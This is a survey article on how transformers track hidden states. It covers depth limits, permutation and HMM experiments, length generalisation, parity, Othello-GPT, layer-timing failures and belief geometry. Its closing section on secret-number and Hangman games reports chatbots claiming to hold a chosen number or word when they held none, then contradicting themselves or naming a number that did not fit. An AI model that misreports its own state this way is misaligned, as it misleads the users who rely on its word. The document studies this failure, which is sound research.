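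Hu and colleagues measured how many steps into a sequence each network could go before its error exceeded a threshold, and kept the best of several runs. On the random HMM and the linear system, a small fixed depth was enough. A two-layer transformer ended training on the random HMM with a loss of 1.401, the same as the recurrent network. On matrix multiplication and the first two cyclic sources, the number of steps a network with L layers could go grew at least roughly as 2ᴸ, so the depth needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the length. However, the 7-layer transformer on matrix multiplication stayed below 26 steps whatever the researchers changed in its training. On rarely revealed cycles, no transformer succeeded even on short sequences.

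The recurrent network reached all 120 steps on every source. It applies the same update at each token, so its chain of computation grows with the sequence.

The deterministic cycles are almost always hard in theory too. Unless they are all powers of a single cycle, they generate the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed depth is enough for this group at every sequence length.

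### How fast old tokens lose influence

Suppose each new token multiplies the influence of the older ones by λ. A network can then keep its error near ε by using only the last

k = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/λ)

tokens, which pairwise combination covers in about log₂ k rounds.

In the linear system, λ can be calculated from p, the variance of the observer's error in each coordinate just after an observation. The next step adds noise of variance 1, which raises the error variance to p + 1. The next observation also has noise of variance 1, and the best weighted average of the prediction and the observation has an error variance of (p + 1)/(p + 2). Once the variance has settled, p equals this value, so p is about 0.618. The newest observation then gets a weight of 0.618, and everything before it shares the remaining 0.382. After five more observations, an old one has less than 1% of its original weight.

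In the stochastic cycles, the effect of the starting belief fades much more slowly. If two observers start with different beliefs and see the same tokens, each token multiplies the distance between their beliefs by a factor between 0.982 and 0.993. At least 11% of the distance remains after 120 tokens, and it takes at least 250 tokens to fall to 1%, so a network has to use the early tokens at the sequence lengths in this experiment. In the deterministic cycles and matrix multiplication, the distance never shrinks.

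As with RRXOR, an observer can soon locate the hidden state of the linear system even though that state never forgets its past. Two points that start apart and receive the same noise stay equally far apart forever, but the old observations become unimportant because the new ones show where the point is now. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, prove a general version of this. Let γ be a number such that any two beliefs that differ by some amount give token probabilities that differ by at least γ times that amount. A window whose length is of the order of

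log(d/ε) / γ⁴

then keeps the average error below ε, where d is the rank of the transition matrix. In Mess3, γ can be as large as the token strength a, which is 0.775 for α = 0.85 and 0.4 for α = 0.6. The bound therefore allows for a window about 14 times longer in the second case. It takes no account of mixing, which also shortens the window. For the first two cyclic sources γ is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

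Hao and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of HMMs. Probes recovered nearby tokens best in lower layers and more distant tokens best in higher ones, as one would expect if the network widened its window step by step.

### The precision that random sources seem to require

Hu and colleagues prove that ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers are enough for sequences of length T from an HMM with deterministic transitions. For an HMM with n states, their network has two heads per layer and a width of 2n² + 6, and the number of bits of precision it needs grows only with log T.

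For HMMs with random moves, their theorem gives the same number of transformer layers but requires on the order of T bits per number. It also adds a final MLP with about log T layers to rescale the result into a belief. The network needs the extra precision because it multiplies the matrices first and rescales only at the end, and the products become tiny. If five tokens are equally likely at each step, any given sequence of 120 tokens has a probability of about 2⁻²⁷⁹, whereas the smallest positive normal 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹²⁶.

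This requirement may come from the construction rather than the task. Rescaling each partial product would keep the numbers in range without changing the final belief. The theorem also assumes that every transition and token probability exceeds some fixed positive value, and in any source that meets this condition, the influence of past states fades. Depth therefore has to grow only to reach the theorem's target error, which shrinks exponentially with T. The stochastic cycles did need more depth in training, but the theorem doesn't cover them because some of their transitions have zero probability.

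### When the data rarely show the state

The rarely revealed cycles have the same kind of state changes as the deterministic cycles, which transformers learned when they were trained to predict the state at every position. A lack of suitable weights therefore can't explain the failure. Hu and colleagues attribute it to a combination of long memory and uninformative tokens.

At each ordinary step, the source has a 1 in 120 chance of moving to a stage in which it emits a signal and then the state. Almost all the other tokens are random, and no model can predict them better than chance. A network might learn to combine two or three moves from short examples, but only about 8% of sequences show the state after ten or fewer ordinary tokens. That is still about 400,000 sequences, so the problem may be that random tokens and long examples outweigh their effect on training.

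The recurrent network learned this source from the same data, so the tokens contain enough information. However, Hu and colleagues tested no transformer deeper than seven layers, and a different order of training examples might have helped. Ordinary text also restates facts much more often than this source does.

### What language models learn about permutations

In the game with three cups, a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of swaps, because a network can count them. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether language models find such a shortcut. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. At every position, the model had to predict the combined result of all the permutations so far.

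The trained models fell into two groups. Some combined neighbouring permutations in pairs, over longer and longer stretches. Others first computed whether the combined permutation was even or odd (its parity), then found the rest by pairwise combination. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model used a complete shortcut, even with three objects, or processed the permutations one at a time.

One experiment distinguished the methods by changing the first permutation in a sequence and then restoring the original activations at the first t positions of one layer. The original answer returns if the information about the first permutation is still in those positions. A model that worked one step at a time would move this information forward by one position per layer, and a complete shortcut would move it to the end within a few layers. In models that combined permutations in pairs, the number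 of initial positions that could be restored without any effect grew exponentially with depth. In the parity models, restoring an intermediate number of positions often recovered everything about the answer except its parity.

Other tests agreed with this division:

- Linear probes could read parity from early layers of the parity models. In the others, they could read it only from the last layer or not at all.
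- Some early attention heads in the parity models attended mainly to odd permutations.
- The parity models learned parity for the whole training length before they learned exact answers, while the others improved on both together.
- On longer sequences, the parity models kept getting parity right after their exact answers had begun to fail. In the others, both failed at the same length.

Li and colleagues caution that a model could show these signs without following either method exactly. Models that used only pairwise combination tended to handle longer sequences better than those that also used the partial shortcut.

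A model's architecture and starting weights affected which method it learned more than its size did. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models usually learned plain pairwise combination when pretrained on text, and the parity method when started from random weights. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Models trained on parity first reliably learned the parity method.

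Small networks may never get beyond the first stage. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers from scratch, mostly with four layers and a width of 256. With three objects, the networks tracked the exact arrangement for a short stretch. After that, they still got the parity right but did no better than chance among the three arrangements that shared it. With four objects, one network tracked the exact arrangement for only nine permutations, even after 5 million training updates. At later positions, it got the parity right 99.7% of the time. In those cases, it got the exact arrangement right 8.3% of the time, which is about chance because 12 arrangements share each parity.

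Zhang and Li link this plateau to the accuracy a predictor can reach by counting the permutations and ignoring their order. Reordering a sequence can change its product only by a combination of commutators, so the counts determine the product up to such a combination. For random sequences, the best accuracy from counts alone approaches 1 divided by the number of permutations that commutators can generate. Commutators generate all 60 even permutations of five objects, so the limit there is 1/60, which is chance. The transformers' accuracy was also at chance beyond the first few positions.

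The plateau is a tendency, not a strict limit. One three-layer transformer learned a finer division of the arrangements of four objects, one that depended on order. Recurrent networks with a similar number of parameters often reached exact tracking.

### Sequences longer than those in training

A network can be perfect at every length in its training data and fail on strings that are only slightly longer. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (August 2026) work out which regular languages transformers can learn from short strings and still handle at greater lengths. Their theory builds on C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. A program can use the results of one count as the condition for another. The same program applies at every length,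 so a network that has learned it on short strings doesn't need to learn anything more for long ones.

The theory separates two very similar-looking languages. One consists of strings made by joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa", and the other of strings made by joining copies of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalised to longer strings in the first language but not the second.

The second language contains a hidden switch. After an initial "a", a string can continue with any sequence of the blocks "ba" and "baab". After "ba" the next letter can be "a" or "b", but after "baab" it must be "b", whatever came before. The latest block therefore overwrites the state, like the tokens that turn a light on or off. C-RASP can't express this, because counting earlier events doesn't show which came last. The first language has no such switch, because no letter takes two different states to the same valid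 state.

Earlier results on expressivity don't capture this difference because they cover every language that some setting of the weights can recognise. One line of theory allows every machine with a solvable group structure, including parity and the light switch, on which transformers fail to generalise. Another, with stricter limits on precision, allows only machines that never return to a state they have left, which excludes the repeated "ab", even though transformers generalise on it. Classical algebra builds every finite machine from switches and simple groups, but C-RASP can express neither. Yang, Veseli and colleagues show that the regular languages it can express are built from matched brackets of limited depth, and they give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a language is in this class.

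They tested the theory on 125 languages. For each, they trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and kept the ones that made no errors within that range. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 500 letters on languages in C-RASP, but it collapsed soon after 50 on the others, even with ten times as much training data.

These networks had no position encodings, and a separator between letters prevented them from reading the latest letter directly. Ordinary language models have position encodings and can read the latest token directly, so they may generalise on some languages that this theory rules out. Another group had concluded that transformers fail on every language whose machine returns to earlier states. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that this group used a different training task and tested only three of the languages on which the two accounts disagree.

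*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar boundary in terms of computer programs. In its easiest class of problems, a program assigns each variable a value only once. In the next class, the program can change the value later, and the paper proves that some of these problems fall outside the set that transformers are thought to generalise on.

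C-RASP also predicts how many layers some sources need. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) used strings with k alternating blocks of a's and b's. To tell whether a position comes after an a and then a b, a program needs one count inside another, and each further block adds another level. They prove that predicting the possible next letters takes k − 2 layers in a network with fixed precision and no position encodings. When trained, one-layer networks got every three-block string right but only 22% of four-block strings, and four-layer networks got every six-block string right but only 49% of seven-block strings. The match was weaker at twelve blocks, where networks with the required ten layers got 62% right. A network that could look at the preceding letter could mark each switch between blocks in one layer and count the marks in the next, so this source needs many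 layers only when position information is missing.

### Why parity is hard to learn

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity, but many experiments have found it hard to train one to do so. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this to parity's high average sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for reporting the first bit.

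An attention head that averages over n bits changes its output by only about 1/n when one bit flips. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this tiny change until it reverses the answer, using large weights or layer normalisation. The magnification also applies to small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that when the inputs are long enough, even a tiny random change to the weights causes an average squared change in the output of at least about

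(average sensitivity) / n

for answers of 1 or −1, provided the network is wide compared with its depth. This ratio is 1 for parity and approaches 0 for the other two functions. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points with much worse solutions all around them, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the trained networks' sensitivity to weight changes rose with string length for parity but barely rose for the other functions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on this work and suggests that, for parity, the MLP has to approximate a function that oscillates as the count switches between even and odd, which increases the curvature of the loss.

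This explanation seems to conflict with the permutation experiments, in which transformers learned parity first. The difference is probably due to the training targets, since Hahn and Rofin's networks received one answer per string, while the permutation networks received one at every position and could learn from short stretches first. Hahn and Rofin also studied networks without a causal mask and leave open whether the same limits apply with one. Their theorem describes very long inputs, so it doesn't rule out learning parity over 100 tokens, but it explains why a solution that works at the training length is likely to fail on longer inputs.

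Sensitivity may also help explain why forgetting makes a source easy to learn. If the influence of old tokens shrinks by a constant factor per step, their total influence stays bounded as the text grows. In the deterministic cycles, by contrast, changing any token, however old, can change the final state.

The table compares the depth that theory requires with what happened in training.

| Property of the source | Depth needed in theory | Depth needed in training | Example |
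|---|---|---|---|
| Old tokens quickly lose influence | Fixed, for a fixed error | Fixed | Random HMM, linear dynamical system |
| No forgetting and no known shortcut | Logarithm of the length is enough | Roughly the logarithm of the length, with the state as a target | Deterministic cycles |
| The same, and tokens rarely show the state | Logarithm of the length is enough | None of 1 to 7 layers worked | Rarely revealed cycles |
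| Order matters, but counting gives a shortcut | Fixed | Language models used pairwise combination; four-layer networks tracked only parity after a short stretch | Three cups |
| Any token can reverse the answer | Fixed | Learnable at the training length with a target at every position, but unreliable beyond it | Parity |
| The latest of several tokens sets the state | Fixed | No tested depth worked far beyond the training length without position encodings | Strings of "ab" and "aabb" |
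| k blocks in a fixed order, without position encodings | k − 2 | Close to k − 2 for up to 11 blocks | Alternating blocks of a's and b's |

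## Signs of these limits in board games, maps and language models

A trained network may get the state of a game, a map or a story wrong because of its architecture, because its training data lacks the cases that would expose a false rule, or because its training objective does not penalise the mistake. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed. Few studies of realistic tasks do this cleanly, though several come close.

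### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A game has at most 60 moves, and a late move can change the colour of discs that have been on the board since the start. As in chess, the moves completely determine the board.

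Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on this task. It learned only from transcripts and never saw a board or the rules (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Probes could still read almost every square from its middle layers. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that linear probes and edits are enough to read and change the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this work led to a two-step account: the network updates its board, then uses it to find the legal moves. Othello-GPT's moves are legal more than 99% of the time.

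Later work disputes how the network computes the board. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) argues that it uses many separate rules, each about a few squares, instead of one procedure that applies everywhere. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to one square and certain squares beside it are occupied, the disc next to it has changed hands. In a 2025 paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues accept both findings, describing the Othello network as having a world model that only partially explains its behaviour, alongside a variety of brittle heuristics.

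Newer work doesn't settle the dispute. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. Three of them (T5, Flan-T5 and BART) read their input without a causal mask, so a readable board doesn't seem to depend on the mask. But both sides already agreed that the board is readable. In the 2025 paper on rule-based neurons, which is more relevant to the dispute, short rules about the board accurately describe roughly half of the neurons in one of the network's layers. This fits the idea of many local rules but leaves the other half of the neurons unexplained.

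Limited depth could be one reason for the heuristics. Eight layers can't replay 60 moves one at a time, so the network has to work out the board another way, and a single layer can apply many local rules in parallel. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites earlier evidence that even a transformer with one layer and one head represents the board linearly, and that the representation gets stronger with depth, as one would expect if each extra layer improved an approximation. However, training could produce the same heuristics even in a network deep enough to replay every move, because each local rule that is usually right lowers the loss. A recurrent network trained on the same games would help to separate these explanations. If depth is the cause, the transformer should do worse than the recurrent network mainly on discs whose colour depends on a long chain of earlier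 captures.

### Taxi routes and the choice of data

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned their behavioural definition of a world model into two tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same state. A model can fail it by treating one state as two. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states, and continuations that are valid after only the first. It checks whether the model allows those continuations after the first sequence and rejects them after the second. A model can fail this test by treating the two states as the same.

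The compression and distinction tests were applied to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both almost always chose legal turns, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from either network more than 90% of the time. Yet the network trained on shortest routes passed the compression test only about one time in ten and missed most of the differences in the distinction test. A map reconstructed from its output contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. The random-walk network found nearly all the differences in the distinction test and passed the compression test about half the time.

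The flaws affected navigation. The network trained on shortest routes nearly always reached its destination, but its success rate fell to about two thirds when the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal turns. The random-walk network performed much better under the same test.

These results suggest that the inconsistent maps came from the training data. A driver on the shortest route never takes a wrong turn, so the training text contains almost no evidence about what to do after one, and a network can reach a low loss without a consistent map. The comparison isn't perfect, because the random walks also provided much more data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found similar evidence in Othello, where they tested one network trained on championship games and another trained on random legal games. Both predicted legal moves well. When two move orders led to the same board, the network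 trained on random games almost always treated them alike, while the one trained on championship games almost never did. A transformer can therefore learn to treat equivalent histories in Othello as the same, at least well enough to pass the test.

Architecture may still contribute to the failures that remained after training on random walks. When two routes meet at an intersection, the transformer's stored keys and values still differ between the routes, and nothing forces later layers to ignore the difference. A recurrent network with a small state has less capacity to store the two histories separately. Training one on the same random walks would show whether it merges them more often.

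### Planets and the choice of objective

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. The predicted forces were badly wrong, though a network that had based its orbit predictions on Newton's law of gravitation should have needed little extra training to get them right. The formulas that best fit these forces made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

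The training objective can explain this without any limit in the architecture. A planet that orbits one star follows an ellipse, so a model can predict its path by continuing the curve, without computing a force. Training on positions rewards this as much as computing the force, as long as both methods predict the positions well.

The researchers also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They make up a function that depends only on the true state, fine-tune the network on a few of the function's values, and check how the network extends it to other inputs. If the network organises its knowledge around the state, it should give the same output for any two inputs that share a state.

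One of their tasks was to track an agent moving back and forth along a line. They compared a transformer with recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba, all trained on the same data with the same objective. All of them predicted the next token almost perfectly, but the transformer did worse on the probe. Only the architecture differed, so it must be the cause. A few examples may be enough to find a state that a recurrent network holds in one place, but not one that a transformer spreads over positions and layers, so the result doesn't show that the transformer tracks the agent less accurately.

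In Othello, all the architectures did poorly on the same probe. The networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often produced incorrect boards that had the same legal moves as the real ones. Because the flaw appears in every architecture, it is more likely to come from the objective, which directly rewards only the next move. Ordinary probes can still succeed on these networks, because researchers fit them on many more boards.

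### A word whose meaning settles too late

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the clearest sign that depth limits a language model. It tested Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, on short texts containing an ambiguous word and a clue to its meaning. In one, the narrator is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model must answer whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model did this almost perfectly, but adding unrelated sentences from Wikipedia sharply reduced its accuracy. The same happened in texts where the clue renamed a country's capital or gave a soldier's gender.

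Their explanation is a race between two processes. The vector at "bank" has to absorb the clue, and the positions of the question have to read the vector at "bank". If the question reads it before the meaning has settled, later corrections at "bank" come too late. Several measurements fit this account:

- The question paid most attention to the ambiguous word in the middle layers.
- By about layer 20, the vector at the last position already revealed which answer the model would give.
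- Blocking attention to the clue reduced accuracy in the early layers but had no effect in the second half of the network.
- Unrelated sentences delayed the layer at which the vector for "bank" held the right meaning.

The researchers then copied the vector for "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model could use the settled meaning in time when processing the question. Accuracy rose on all three kinds of text. Extra processing could have caused the gain, since the copied vector passed through some layers twice. But the gain was similar when the researchers held the vector fixed through all the layers in between, so it came from making the meaning available earlier.

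The size of the gain is less certain, because Lepori and colleagues tried many combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any combination gave the right answers. Adding random noise, also with many attempts, helped far less, so the search alone doesn't explain the effect.

Copying the vector changes neither the weights nor the text, so the order of the layers is part of the cause. The weights also matter, because different weights might settle the meaning of "bank" sooner or let the question attend directly to the fishing rod. The architecture limits how many layers the network has to settle the meaning, and training affects how often it does so in time. Mozer and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash advised a man with a fishing rod on footwear for a river bank, then answered that he was highly likely to find a cash machine there. They add that newer and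 more powerful models make this error much less often.

Questions that need two facts show the same problem. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, which it usually does in early layers at the word "Imagine". It then looks up his spouse in later layers at the end of the prompt. If the first step finishes late, the layers that could have supplied the second fact may already have run. Copying a vector from a later layer back to an earlier one produced the right answer in up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong. This figure counts a case as fixed if any of the attempted copies worked, so it measures how often the model had usable knowledge rather than how well copying would work as a practical repair.

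### How deep models use their layers

Neither task needs anywhere near 42 successive steps. The models had enough layers in total but didn't always complete the steps in the right ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found further signs in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models that large models don't use depth as the theory would allow. Compared with layers in the first half, those in the second half changed the residual stream much less, and skipping one of them had a much smaller effect on later computation. The models didn't build up intermediate results over more layers when questions required more steps.

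Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps from the layers of a smaller model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model resembled the middle of the large one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new steps, its last layers would have had no good match. They conclude that deeper models mostly spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

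A language model may therefore fail well before it reaches the proven depth limits, because training never taught it to use all its layers in sequence. Training on ordinary text may rarely reward long chains of dependent steps within a single pass. Researchers could train the same model on text with many more such chains and measure whether its later layers do more, to find out whether the data or the architecture is responsible.

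### Looking up what a character believes

A language model can also avoid a long chain of updates by postponing the work. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories in which two characters each change an object and may not see what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes is in the bottle.

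The model seems to look up what a character believes when it reaches a question, rather than keep a running list of beliefs for each character. It gives each character, object and drink a label that records its order in the story, such as first or second character. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle at the position of "beer". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention uses these labels to find the matching entry, and a further step retrieves the word "beer". If the story states that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another label for that relation, which it uses to retrieve Bob's actions when answering a question about Carla. Prakash and colleagues tested each step by transplanting activations between stories and checking that the answer changed as predicted.

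This method suits a causal transformer because the model can process "beer" without information about the question that follows. But it works only because each belief in these stories depends on one or two events. If Bob poured the contents of one container into another twenty times, finding one matching entry wouldn't be enough.

### Searching for belief geometry in Gemma

Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so researchers who look for belief geometry in a language model don't know in advance what the shapes they find would represent. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026) describes a first attempt with Gemma-2-9B.

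A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Levinson used one with 16,384 directions, trained on layer 20. He grouped directions that lie close to a common low-dimensional space, then tested whether the activity within each group filled a shape with three or more corners. Thirteen groups looked promising, and he ran the same tests on three groups of randomly chosen directions for comparison.

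A triangle can appear even if the model holds no belief, for instance if three directions are active in three different kinds of text. Levinson therefore checked whether the position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single direction did. Five of the thirteen groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and no random group passed in the tabulated results.

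He then pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Only eight of the thirteen groups had corner descriptions clear enough for this test. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, and the highest score among the random groups was 0.358. Only one group scored above all the random ones. It was also the only one of the five groups that passed the prediction test to qualify for steering, so the other four remain untested for a causal effect.

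The surviving group seems to separate text by grammatical person into text about others, text in the first person, and text that addresses the reader. The evidence for this group is weak. The judge could hardly recognise the third corner even in unaltered text, so the reliable effect runs along a line between the first two. Levinson excluded shapes with only two corners from the search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature. The group's advantage in prediction also vanished in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain and a belief state should matter most.

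The strongest group in the prediction test did better than its best single direction, both near the corners and in the interior, but its corners had no clear meaning. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They also aren't strong evidence against belief states in Gemma, because the method can miss part of the structure. On a small transformer trained on five sources with known beliefs, it recovered all five but explained only 61% of the variation on average, and it may miss more in a language model.

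The effect of steering may also depend on the path the activations take. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Its activations for the seven answers lie on a loop. Moving the activations along the loop shifted the predicted answer through the days in order, while moving them in a straight line made the probabilities jump between days that aren't neighbours. Steering in a straight line can therefore miss ways in which the shape of the activations affects the output. But the days are answers the model is about to give, and the intervention was at layer 28 of 32, so the experiment doesn't test beliefs about a hidden state.

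### A number that nobody has written down

If a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 100 without revealing it, and the chatbot says it has chosen one, does that number exist?

If the model has written nothing but this reply, its weights and the text determine its activations. Chatbots make random choices only when they select the next token. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the stored keys and values therefore contain nothing beyond what the text determines. Rerunning the conversation up to that point would produce the same activations, so they can hold an unwritten number only if the text determines it.

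In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) set out to prove a stronger result, that a model limited to the visible conversation can't answer consistently with a fixed word while the conversation still allows other words. Their proof assumes that the same text could go with different secret words, so it rules out only a secret that varies independently of the text. It doesn't rule out a model that always chose "planet", which would answer consistently while the conversation still allowed other words.

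A model could still play fairly by deriving a number from the exact wording of the conversation, storing it in its activations and reading it again at each turn. The number would look random to a user. The mask permits this, although layers below the one that holds the number couldn't use it. If models don't play this way, training is part of the reason.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model received a text in which it had already agreed to think of a number from 1 to 10, followed by a question about one number. If it held a number, the probabilities of "yes" across the ten questions should add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, meaning they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but it said "yes"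 to 7 about 60% of the time and to 6 about 20% of the time. Because the opening text was the same in every trial, a number held in the activations would also have been the same, and the model would have said "yes" only to that number; instead, it was choosing its answer when the question arrived.

A second test by Huang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5%, so most of these contradictions have some cause other than the model not having chosen an object.

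Baldelli and colleagues used a cleaner method. After four turns, they split the conversation into several branches, asked for the secret in one and asked about a different candidate in each of the others. A model with a fixed secret should confirm the candidate that matches it and reject the rest. Four open reasoning models did so in only 2% to 12% of Hangman games when the software discarded their private reasoning after each turn, but in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Only the text available to the model changed, so the missing text must have caused most of the failures. Results were less consistent in a game where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and one model reached only 16% even with its reasoning kept.

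A model that has no secret number can still avoid contradicting itself by picking, at each turn, any number that fits its earlier answers and replying as if that were the secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that no user could distinguish such a host from an honest one by the outcome of the games. To do this, the model must work out which numbers remain possible, which amounts to tracking a belief state. Contradictions in a single conversation therefore measure how well a model tracks the consequences of its own answers, while the branching test shows whether it holds a secret.

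Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice on November 26, 2026. The assistant had to choose a five-digit number and score each guess by how many digits were in the right place and how many were right but misplaced. There are 27,216 possible numbers. In all five games, it claimed to have chosen one, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh guess. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the player guessed it, the assistant replied that only two digits were right. The assistant was asked for its number at the end of each game. In four games it named one that didn't fit its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

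In the simulations, a host that takes the earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games. The results for ChatGPT Voice fit a host that takes them into account on about 30% of turns, and on 60% at most. Five games are too few for a precise estimate, and all five were played in Turkish, on one account, with a voice product.

Other current models have failed in text. Baldelli and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, and all three replied as if they were holding a word when they were not. Gemini's reasoning summary gave the word as "galaxy", but one turn later it gave "jungle", so Gemini answered that the word contained no A. Mozer and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Thinking wrote 42 in its reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, even though the number was available to it. They suggest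 that developers may have trained some other models to avoid this failure.

Some games of this kind don't test whether a model can remember something it hasn't written down. *Lying to Win* (2026) requires the model to restate its chosen object in a separate field at every turn, so if the model then denies having chosen it, the reason can't be the lack of a written record.

Whether the newest text models still fail depends partly on whether the software keeps their earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Context windows* states that its API now keeps this reasoning by default for recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, whereas it removed it for many older ones. If a model writes a number in reasoning that is kept, it can read that number at later turns. None of these tests covers the newest models with their reasoning kept, so how reliably they write the number down and then use it is unknown.

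## What changes when the state can be written down or carried forward

A model that writes its secret number into reasoning it can reread no longer has to hold the number in its activations. Such changes can test the depth account. If transformers fail to track a state because they have too few layers, carrying the state forward should help greatly on the deterministic cycles and on permutations of five objects, where early steps never stop affecting the state and no shortcut is known. It should help little on Mess3, random HMMs or text that repeats earlier text, where a few layers are already enough.

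### Writing the state down

A result that a transformer computes in its top layers at one position can't reach the lower layers at later positions. Chain of thought gets around this because the unembedding turns the result into a token, which enters the bottom layer at the next position, where every layer can use it. In the cup game, a model that writes down the ball's place after every swap needs only the last place it wrote and the next swap. Each step is then a single lookup, so a fixed number of layers can follow any number of swaps, even with five cups, as long as the model writes one token per swap.

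Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer still solves only problems in TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with log n, where n is the input length. If the model writes log₂ n binary digits, there are only n possible chains, so a circuit can examine all of them at once. For each chain, it checks whether the model would have written every digit given the ones before it, and it uses the one chain that passes. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains is a higher power of n, which TC⁰ also allows. But the theorem is about growth with n, and ten written tokens may still help a great deal in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ chains, far more than any real circuit could check.

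Extra layers help more than extra tokens here, because a number of layers that grows with log n is enough to recognize every regular language. Combining the inputs in pairs produces about n/2 results in the first round. A single layer can compute all of them at once, while each written token adds only one.

A network that can handle b updates in one pass needs to write its state only once every b tokens. Hu and colleagues trained transformers this way and called the method block chain of thought. Without it, neither a three-layer transformer on the deterministic cycles nor a four-layer one on matrix multiplication stayed accurate for 60 steps. Both did when the researchers fed the output back in every 8 tokens. They recommend choosing b according to how many steps the network can manage unaided.

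The method slows training because each block has to wait for the output of the one before. For a sequence of T steps, training time grows in proportion to T³/b instead of T². By Hu and colleagues' formula, training on 60 steps takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training when b is 8, and about 20 times as long when b is 1.

Block chain of thought also requires a state to write down. On the two sources where it worked, the researchers trained the network to output the true state, so its output was a complete summary of the past. On the rarely revealed cycles, the network outputs a forecast of the next token, and at most steps the best forecast gives every move the same probability. Feeding that forecast back would add no information about the state, and Hu and colleagues conclude the method can't help there.

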